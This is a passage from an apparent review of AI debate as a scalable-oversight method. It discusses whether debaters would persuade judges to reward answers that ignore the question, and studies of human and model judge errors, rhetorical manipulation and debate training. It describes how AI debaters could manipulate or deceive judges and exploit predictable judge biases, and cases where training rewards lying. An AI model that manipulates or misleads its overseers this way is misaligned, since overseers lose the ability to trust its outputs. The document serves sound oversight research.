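If he is right, the training objective is whatever skilled debaters can persuade the judge to reward. The written rule influences this, because judges give some weight to doing what they agreed to do. The judge's values and biases and the arguments the debaters can find also influence it. Specifying the judge would then mean predicting how a particular person would respond to the best case anyone could make for breaking the rule.

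A judge who recognises the correct answer but votes against it doesn't supply the good human input that the safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs.

Collman worries mainly about what happens during training, before debate reaches its limit. He thinks many people have a confused picture of what debate would do in the limit, but he doesn't claim that it would produce misaligned behaviour there. If training had no end and the system always told people the best available way to improve the world, he would call that a good problem to have.

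He expects the change to be gradual. Debaters might first clarify a question, then adjust it, generalise it and add information, before ignoring it. He thinks this could become a practical problem fairly soon after a general question-answering system becomes useful, once it is better than its users at deciding what they should ask next. The value of its information would also have to outweigh the harm the judge sees in breaking the rule, and judges differ a lot in how much harm they see.

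At that point, developers could no longer steer training by choosing the questions. A question about irrigation would produce the same advice as one about arithmetic, and the advice would change only if the world changed, for example because the developers had taken it. Restricting a system to technical questions, as Buhl and colleagues do, would also achieve little as a safety measure, because the answers could be about anything. A debater looking for a weakness in the judge could choose the subject as well as the argument, and a radical plan to save the world might appeal to many judges more than a reminder to follow the rules.

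At every step of a debate, Bob can use his next statement to support his earlier advice or to add more advice. Eventually, new advice will impress the judge more than further support for the old. Collman therefore expects transcripts full of important claims with only just enough justification. That much justification would be fine for a suggestion that people can test easily and safely. But perhaps neither debater has a reason to check whether a test that looks safe really is.

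### Whether the judge has a reason to obey

The harm to training gives the judge a reason to follow the rule. If voting for Bob would ruin a useful question-answering system, a judge who cares about consequences should vote for Alice. Collman finds this argument plausible, but thinks it works only when Bob's information isn't much more valuable than a direct answer. If the question is trivial, Bob can also argue that the system needs practice only on important ones, so this is a good place to make an exception.

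He thinks the harm to training is a better argument for a mixed policy than for strict obedience. The judge would favour the better direct answer with probability *p* and the more valuable non-answer with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* depends on the context. But in a zero-sum game, debaters tend not to reproduce this mixture. If *p* is 0.7 for some kind of question, a debater who answers directly beats one who doesn't 70% of the time, so both learn to answer directly every time. If *p* is 0.3, both learn never to answer directly. The policy could still separate important questions from trivial ones, as long as the judge's *p* is above one half for the important ones.

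### Possible remedies

One proposal is to discard the outputs of any debate that a person judges and use the person's verdict only as training data. Users would see outputs only from debates judged by an AI model that predicts human verdicts. The person would then have no reason to vote for an answer in order to get people to act on it. Collman thinks this changes very little, because Bob can still argue that a vote for him will encourage better outputs in future.

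Developers could look for a judge who believes in following rules whatever the consequences, whom Collman calls "Kant 2.0". A skilled debater might talk this judge out of that belief. The judge's inflexibility could also do harm, for example if the judge rewarded an accurate answer that contained dangerous information. A second judge who does consider consequences could screen the answers for such dangers, but Collman doubts that any person would keep to the rule in all circumstances. He expects better judges, or teams of them, to delay the problem but not solve it.

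Restricting the answers looks more effective. If Bob can say only "yes" or "no", or pick from a list, he can't offer a plan for saving the world as his answer. The judge could still choose the wrong answer for its consequences, but Collman thinks the restriction removes the problem in practice. He mostly raises the familiar objection that a yes/no format excludes useful answers, and adds that reaching an open-ended answer through a long series of such questions is slow. He may overestimate how much the restriction helps, because the debaters still argue in free text. By his own account, they can offer valuable information at any step, so Bob could put his plan in the argument for "yes".

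A third AI system could take part in every debate as an advocate for the rule, but it isn't clear what its training signal would be without a judge who already keeps to the rule. Collman's deeper objection is that if there were a persuasive case for following the rule, the debaters would already know it. One of them could answer directly and use that case to win. If optimal debaters don't do this, the case isn't persuasive enough, and an advocate couldn't make it so.

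He allows that an advocate might still succeed, say, 30% of the time. But a debater who answers the question directly against an opponent who ignores it would then have an expected payoff of 2(0.3) − 1 = −0.4, and would do better to ignore the question too. After enough training, there may be no direct answer left for the advocate to defend.

Collman concludes that getting reliable answers from highly capable debaters seems to require a non-human judge for every verdict, not only for most verdicts as a way to save money. A model that predicts human verdicts would not work, because it would learn to predict the exceptions people make. The judge would have to serve human values by sticking to its task instead of applying those values afresh in each debate. He doesn't know how to build such a judge, though he thinks there may be an approach he would trust. Current models can also be swayed.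 *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that models gave maths solutions higher marks when persuasive wording was added, even though the solutions were no more correct. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge model from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance across twelve tests of bias.

The last remedy is to limit what the judge sees to one narrow claim, as in the recursive format of Barnes and colleagues. Suppose the judge is told to check whether 6 + 14 is 21 and to accept certain earlier conclusions as true, one of which is that the judge should disregard the instructions. The judge sees this odd conclusion without the long argument that led to it, and will probably just check the sum. Collman expects this problem to be less severe in such formats, but he is wary of claiming that a superintelligent debater couldn't use 1,000 characters to persuade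 a carefully chosen, well-trained judge to break the rule.

This seems the most promising remedy for human judges, because Bob's case depends on convincing the judge of many things about the world. But it requires questions that break down into small claims, and unstable arguments already make breaking them down difficult.

### Objections from readers

The reader who pointed out that the judge can use both answers also argued that a rational judge would choose the question-ignoring answer only if it were best, in which case there is no problem. Only manipulation would then explain a bad verdict, and the argument about consequences would add nothing.

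Collman replied that he hadn't assumed rational judges. He expects everyone to have inconsistencies that optimal debaters would exploit. Justified exceptions matter because they make unjustified ones harder to detect. If a well-aligned system always answered the question, developers could treat a failure to answer as a warning sign. If it sometimes has good reason not to answer, they can't easily tell whether the judge made a principled exception or was manipulated by the debater. A second layer of oversight wouldn't necessarily help, since the winning exceptions would then be those that persuade both the judge and the overseers.

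That reply is persuasive, but it makes the problem more like ordinary judge error than the original argument suggests. It adds a reason to expect the errors to be hard to recognise.

Another reader thought this too optimistic, arguing that optimal play against a human judge might resemble hacking a badly written program. The outputs might put the judge into a trance or cause lasting harm, and the reader would be surprised if they contained useful advice. Collman answered that such outcomes seem much less likely when the judge sees only about 1,000 characters from each debater. In any case, he was describing what happens even if debate otherwise works as intended.

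A third reader had assumed that training was over, so the verdict couldn't affect future answers. Collman said he was mainly concerned with training. But he thought that if the training signal had been the debaters' only convincing reason to ignore questions, they would probably go back to answering them once they knew training had ended. The reader suspected that they might keep ignoring them. A better judging rule can't settle this, because it depends on how learned behaviour carries over to new conditions.

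### What experiments could test

Collman suggested that researchers might test the argument, and asked how they could do so without assuming the conclusion. No published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

The second and fifth steps are the easiest to study with people. Researchers could give judges a clear instruction and a choice between a correct answer and useful information on another subject, then vary how valuable the information is. They could tell some judges that their verdicts will train the system and others that training has ended. If judges are tempted to break the rule because their verdicts train the system, the first group should break it more often. The judges would have to believe that the stakes were real, which is hard to arrange in a laboratory. To test the fourth step, researchers could ask capable systems for the most valuable thing they can say in a fixed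 space, and see how much the responses depend on the question. The third step can't be tested directly because it concerns optimal debaters, which don't exist yet.

Most debate experiments can't show whether a judge will keep to the rule under persuasion, because their format restricts the answers debaters can defend. Anthropic (2023), for instance, described a research agenda in which each question has two possible answers and each debater must defend the one assigned to it, so neither can offer an answer on another subject.

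The closest evidence is about model judges outside debate. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They changed only a sentence or two of the judge's instructions, telling it either that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or permanently removed, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. They report that the judges became 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points more lenient on average across two safety benchmarks, although their detailed results for those benchmarks average only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

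The largest shift on those benchmarks came when one judge read that high scores would lead to wide deployment. It flagged 23.3% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe, down from 33.1%, although a judge who cared about consequences should have become stricter. On the other safety benchmark, the same sentence made this judge slightly stricter on every type of response. Gupta and colleagues doubt that the judges were reasoning about consequences, and suggest that training had given the judges a general tendency to avoid conflict. The experiment shows that mentioning consequences can change a verdict, but not whether a debater could win by appealing to them, because nobody in it argued for breaking the instructions.

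## How often human judges err, and in which direction

Even a judge who sincerely follows the rule can reach the wrong verdict. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. But an accuracy figure is hard to interpret on its own. If judges pick the right answer in 80% of debates, the debates may have informed them, they may have been able to answer most of the questions without the debates, or they may have favoured debaters who sounded better and happened to be right. An experiment has to separate the effects of the judge's prior knowledge, the information in the debate and the debaters' rhetoric, and most experiments isolate only one or two of these.

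### What to compare a debate with

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which judges see the question and the possible answers but no arguments. If judges are right 55% of the time on their own and 70% of the time after a debate, the debate seems to have added 15 percentage points. Researchers can have a separate group answer without a debate, or they can record each judge's belief before and after the debate. The second method also shows who changed their mind. A rise from 55% to 70% could mean that 15 judges in 100 corrected a mistake, or that 35 corrected one while 20 switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

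Direct answering can't show whether the judge needed two debaters. To test that, researchers use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, usually the right one half the time and the wrong one otherwise. A judge who always believes the adviser is then right 50% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes this setup as a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, in which one system talks to one person who can't check what it says.

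In open consultancy, the adviser defends whichever answer it chooses, which is closer to how real systems behave than defending wrong answers half the time. If it chooses the right answer 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees will be right 75% of the time without examining anything. This makes open consultancy much harder for other oversight methods to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat it with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser.

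Recchia and colleagues also found a case in which what looked like good oversight may have been the judges' own knowledge. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But when Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts for the general-knowledge questions, they found that people had taken fewer turns when they were right (4.5 on average) than when they were wrong (5.6). People who asked the model nothing did best. They may simply have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything the person does. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the transcripts alone can't confirm this explanation.

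### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In the first experiments with human judges, debate did not help them answer questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) reported this result for one-turn debates, and a second paper reported it for two turns. Results were better when debaters could read a text that the judge could not, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

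*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used this design in 2023. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science-fiction story and defended opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The quotations made up about 3.5% of the story. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no prior knowledge to use, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

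Judges reported a new probability after every round and decided when to stop. If a judge extended the debate *t* times and ended by giving the right answer a probability of *p*, the judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

This rewards honest reporting. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Reporting 70% earns −0.88 on average, before the deduction for length, while exaggerating to 90% earns −1.10, because the penalty for being wrong is much larger. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. The two debaters' scores add up to −2 if the judge stays undecided and to about −3.5 if the judge is 90% sure, so their combined score is highest when the judge learns nothing. Kovařík had warned about shared interests of this kind, although they probably mattered little to students competing for places on a leaderboard.

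The judging rule was milder than the one Irving and colleagues had in mind. The researchers asked judges to identify the answer the question's author had marked as correct, and didn't tell them to punish lies. Judges still tended to rule against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. Sometimes this gave the wrong result, because the debater defending the correct answer had misread the story or, in at least one case, had lied on purpose to try to win.

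| Who argued | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% |

When humans did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that ambiguity in some of the questions limited achievable accuracy to about 92.5%. The comparison is imperfect because they only added consultancy in June, four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

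The consultancy results also depend on how good the adviser is at deception. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Its arguments for wrong answers were so poor that judges could often detect the deception, and judges still had some doubts when the adviser was honest.

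Consultancy should work less well when the adviser is a better liar, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate. In debates, by contrast, judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But when debate does better than consultancy, some of the gap may come from how badly a skilled liar can mislead a judge who hears nobody else.

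In both experiments the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, so a dispute often depended on a passage that one side could quote. An opponent clearly helps a judge find the facts in a document, but the experiments did not test whether an opponent helps as much when the debaters and the judge have the same facts and differ only in how well they reason.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also examines the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, often finding several causes in one debate. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition of the judge's. Rhetoric or style was involved in only 8%, or two of about two dozen debates.

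Some of these mistakes look easy to prevent. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could expose the other's lies. A rule could require a second round, and another round whenever the judge changes sides. Overconfidence may be harder to fix. Judges who were at least 95% sure of their verdict in these debates were right only 88% of the time.

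### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People judging a debate about a story they haven't read have no prior opinion about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have already made up their minds, and grouped judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical views. The setup is close to the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, since two sides argue over a factual claim.

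*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used a similar design with less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and found larger gains for people than Rahman and colleagues did. Its judges also started out less accurate.

Each topic had a true and a false general belief, and more specific statements that fit one or the other. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and find it more plausible that the government merely paid for research. The judges gave their general belief, chose between the two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

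The project included 507 people, but the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is based on 92 of them, and the comparison with consultancy on another 80.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence beforehand | 58 | 57 |
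| Average confidence afterwards | 68 | 73 |

Despite the paper's title, debate didn't lead more people to correct a mistake than consultancy did. About a fifth of the judges did so in either case. But only 4 of the 92 people who read a debate abandoned a right answer, compared with 18 of the 80 who talked to a single adviser. Having a second debater seems mainly to have protected people from being talked out of right answers. Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more, but didn't make them more accurate on average.

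Debate judges still performed poorly. After reading, 53 of the 92 were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. But they weren't guessing at random, since they kept more of the 38 initially correct answers than the half or so that guessing would have kept. The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks because the two groups started ten points apart. Afterwards they were nine points apart in the other direction, with a rough 95% interval of −6 to +24 points for groups of this size.

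The average also combines two very different groups. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges whose general belief was true, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those whose general belief was false. The second group improved more but still did worse than chance.

The researchers also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different aspect of the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, but the later figure was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers base their claim on finding no significant difference between these judges and those who answered the debated question. The interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the experiment can't rule out that much of the benefit disappears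 on related questions.

### Groups of judges, and model judges

The best human results in the same paper come from 72 groups of three whose members never met. The researchers formed each group from people who had read the same debate in different experiments. The groups scored 62.5% by majority vote and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more.

These groups improved by more than 19 points, but voting contributed less than that suggests. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, individual accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A majority vote moves accuracy further from 50%, in whichever direction the individuals already lean, so voting lowered the groups' starting accuracy as well as raising their final accuracy.

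In one experiment, letting judges talk to each other raised their confidence but not their accuracy. After reading debates, 127 people discussed them in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person instead discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

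Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy straight after the debate. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in that analysis. Developers could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but at this threshold they would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

Model judges answered most questions correctly without seeing any arguments. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

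The researchers wrote a general belief, either true or false, into the model judges' instructions so that some would start out wrong. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, although neither change was significant by itself. People with false beliefs had instead moved towards the truth. This contrast is hard to interpret because the models were also told to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been obeying the first of these instructions.

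Panels of models did best when their members differed. After discussion, the accuracy of panels of seven different judges rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, a judge alone with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge alone with the wrong answer. Forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The mixed panels varied both the models and their personas, so the experiment can't show which helped. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any method.

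### Judges who trust the system they are checking

Judges can also start with a belief about the debater, such as that it is usually right. They may well know which answer a capable system prefers, and this can affect how they look at the evidence.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read an argument by the model for each of the two possible answers. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who had read both arguments were right on 73%, and the others on 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

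Reading both arguments made people less deferential to the model. The average shift towards the model's answer would have left someone who started out undecided 74% sure of it, instead of 83%. In an analysis that wasn't planned in advance, these readers were also right more often on the questions where the model was wrong. But their stated probabilities were less accurate overall, which is a drawback if the debaters' rewards depend on those probabilities.

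Recchia and colleagues call this a one-turn debate, but the model writes both arguments, neither includes a rebuttal of the other, and the judge then talks to the model alone.

In their main experiment, which had no opponent, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, showed them GPT-4's answers and had them spend about 20 minutes per question checking online. Half also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so always agreeing with them would have been slightly more accurate than checking them.

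People were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. They often took the lack of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged that only 39% of the research points for the wrongly answered questions would have led a layperson towards the right answer.

A debater on the other side would have an incentive to find the contradicting evidence and show it to the judge. The experiment therefore shows the problem an opponent must overcome, but not whether an opponent can overcome it. Debate researchers could test this by telling the judge beforehand which answer the system prefers, as Recchia and colleagues recommend for oversight experiments in general. This would also be closer to ordinary use than a neutral start, because users of a debate-trained system see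 its opening answer first.

### How far rhetoric moves a verdict

The experiments on beliefs compare people before and after a debate, so they can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of how a debater presents it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) varies the presentation and tries to hold the evidence fixed.

One study used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most. Both models set the scene, made their accusation and replied to the other. The researchers then produced sixteen more versions of each story's debate, in which one side's accusation and reply used one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, fallacious reasoning, professional jargon or extra length. The honest side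 used the technique in half of these versions, and the dishonest side used it in the other half. This made 68 debates, and each of 369 people judged one of them.

The manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win nearly 59% of the time by using them, whether right or wrong.

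| Technique | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No technique had a significant effect on its own, and the study doesn't show which works best. The figure for length may not reflect rhetoric alone, because the longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason.

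The researchers also screened the debates by showing every manipulated version to six language models. They kept a version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated another. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric selected to work on model judges, not of rhetoric in general. This is arguably the more relevant quantity for debate training, where a judge model would also supply most of the rewards. The result suggests that tricks that work on models can also work on people. The screening's contribution to the 8.6 points is unknown because nobody judged unscreened versions.

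Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder. The two halves were about the same size, so overall accuracy must have been around 52%. The researchers didn't ask judges for an opinion before the debate, so the results can't show whether the arguments helped them.

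Judges who noticed the manipulation may have resisted it. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But they were asked to identify it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased. Only about 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side.

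Among the judges who explained their decision, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. The judge's instructions could therefore say to concentrate on physical evidence, but this would need testing first, because more careful people may be both more accurate and more interested in physical evidence. Debaters trained with a judge following that instruction would also learn to talk about physical evidence, whether or not it supported their case.

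### Why a predictable error matters more than a random one

None of these experiments trained debaters on the judges' verdicts, so they measure how often people err when debaters have had little or no chance to learn what those people fall for. What happens during training depends less on how often judges err than on whether a debater can cause the errors.

Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of debates because of lapses of attention unrelated to the arguments. Honest Alice still wins 80% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.6, and Bob can do nothing to improve his odds. Training will take longer, because some rewards go to the wrong debater, but on average it still favours honesty. Now suppose another judge is wrong in only 5% of debates, but is wrong whenever a liar cites an impressive statistic. Once Bob has learned this, he will cite one every time. The second judge therefore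 gives a much worse training signal, despite having looked much better in testing.

Both debaters can exploit some predictable errors. If judges favour long speeches, both can make them, and in self-play both copies of the network would learn to. The advantage might then cancel out, leaving debates tedious but no less accurate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* manipulated only one side at a time, so nobody knows whether the advantage would cancel out with its four techniques.

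A preference for what the judge already believes can't cancel out in this way, because only one debater is defending that belief. The figures from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* show how this could turn the reward around. Judges with a true general belief sided with the honest debater 70.2% of the time, and those with a false one 44.4% of the time. If a fraction *f* of the judges hold the false belief, the honest debater's chance of winning is

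0.702 − 0.258*f*

which drops below one half when *f* is above about 78%. These numbers come from fewer than 50 people in each group, so the threshold is only a rough illustration. The debaters in the experiment didn't know what the judges believed, either. Trained debaters would learn which misconceptions are common, and if they could choose their answers, they would choose the ones that most people already accept.

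The experiment balanced judges who shared the misconception with judges who didn't, and the honest debater won 57.6% of the time on average. If nine in ten judges shared the misconception, the same win rates within each group would give the honest debater a 47% chance of winning, so training would reward lying.

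## Replacing the human judge with a model

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a fairly small language model to debate. The training had two rounds of 1,252 questions each, and every question needed eight verdicts per round, or about 20,000 verdicts in total. At ten minutes per verdict, the most that OpenAI wanted its human judges to spend in 2019, a person would need more than 3,300 hours.

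Longer tasks make this worse. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. No person could judge that much text quickly. They expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

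### Two ways to specify a judge model

One option, which Irving and colleagues had in mind, is to train a model to predict human verdicts. The specification is then a collection of past verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues made their judge this way, by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two earlier experiments, one of them reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated.

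A judge of this kind learns the mistakes in its training verdicts, so if people often miss a certain flaw, it will too. As Collman pointed out, it will also learn any exceptions that people make on purpose. It makes new errors when debates stop resembling those in its training data. Arnesen and colleagues' judge at first sided with their new AI adviser only 36% of the time. Either the adviser was less skilled than the people and GPT-4 models in the judge's training data, or its arguments were just different from theirs.

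The other option is to give a general language model a written rule or scoring guide. The specification is then the text plus the model's interpretation of it. This approach is quick to set up and revise because it needs no human verdicts, and it doesn't copy the habits of a particular group of judges. But without human verdicts, nobody can measure how far the model's interpretation differs from a person's. General models also have biases that aren't in the rule. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they gained no reliable benefit from hearing a debate.

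### Order, length and a change of model

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured some of these biases in eight models from two families. On 419 pairs of responses chosen to be hard to judge, the smallest model changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. The four models in the stronger family changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. If one response is better, a verdict that depends on the order must be wrong in one of the two orders, so a flip rate of 14.7% alone accounts for an error rate of about 7%. They also added generic padding to responses to measure bias towards length, which was 0.547 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for the stronger family.

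In debate training, the judge's bias towards length is more dangerous than its position bias, because a debater can exploit it by writing more. Debaters don't choose the order in which the judge sees them, and developers can randomise it, as Arnesen and colleagues did.

A larger or newer model was not reliably a better judge. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the same family. Only two showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the two smallest models. No judge was best on all four datasets. A developer who upgrades the judge during training therefore changes the training objective and may not improve it.

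The code that reads a judge model's output is also part of the judge's specification, because in training a debater's rewards would depend on the verdicts that code records, including any it fills in. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judge models argue with each other before voting, and the weakest model's accuracy appeared to rise by about 30 percentage points when its partner was much stronger. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first response by default, and it kept no log of how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from these default votes.

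### When debate helps a weak judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by Zachary Kenton and others, tested whether a weaker model can judge stronger ones, as Irving and colleagues had expected. The tasks covered reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the adviser's side was assigned at random, though by less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On reading comprehension, with the text hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, that comparison gave mixed results.

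Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the condition that determines whether debate succeeds. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also argued for or against the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

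Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge checked, one adviser | Judge checked, debate | Change in score with debate |
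|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 99% | 98% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82% | 31% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, though the gain in the first shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In all three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge verifies it. The debater was better at checking answers than at producing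 them in every pairing, so this advantage alone is not enough for debate to help.

The two parts of the condition held or failed together in all five pairings, so we can't tell which part matters more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post rewritten in June, the same researchers instead say that the judge must be above a capability threshold. That threshold can't be a simple success rate, because the two logic judges benefited from debate even though they could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles themselves, while a code judge that could solve 59.0% of its problems did not benefit.

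Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals changed 1% to 6% of verdicts in the three successful pairings and did not improve the score. This suggests a simpler procedure for labelling answers, with one solution, one critique and one verdict. But the critics were not trained to win and were free to agree with the proposer, so the experiment tested whether a judge can use a second opinion, not whether it can resist a critic trained to win against it.

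### Training debaters on a model's verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues did train their debaters, using the reading-comprehension format in which only the debaters can see the story. They assigned each debater an answer to defend. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. A speech's reward was the average probability that the judge gave to the debater's answer at the end. Training made the debater more likely to write speeches like the one with the higher reward in each pair.

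The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% for the version that had only learned to imitate earlier debates. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate, although none of the rewards depended on the true answer. When the researchers trained a single adviser to persuade the same judge, the adviser became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

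The training also changed how they argued. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while the adviser seemed to quote less and repeated 98% of its quotations in its second speech. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o as judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for advisers, which suggests that some of what they learned worked only on the judge they trained with.

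Little of this improvement seems to have come from refutation. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two advisers who couldn't see each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates. The story was hidden from the judge, so just quoting more of it helped.

### Approval rises while accuracy falls

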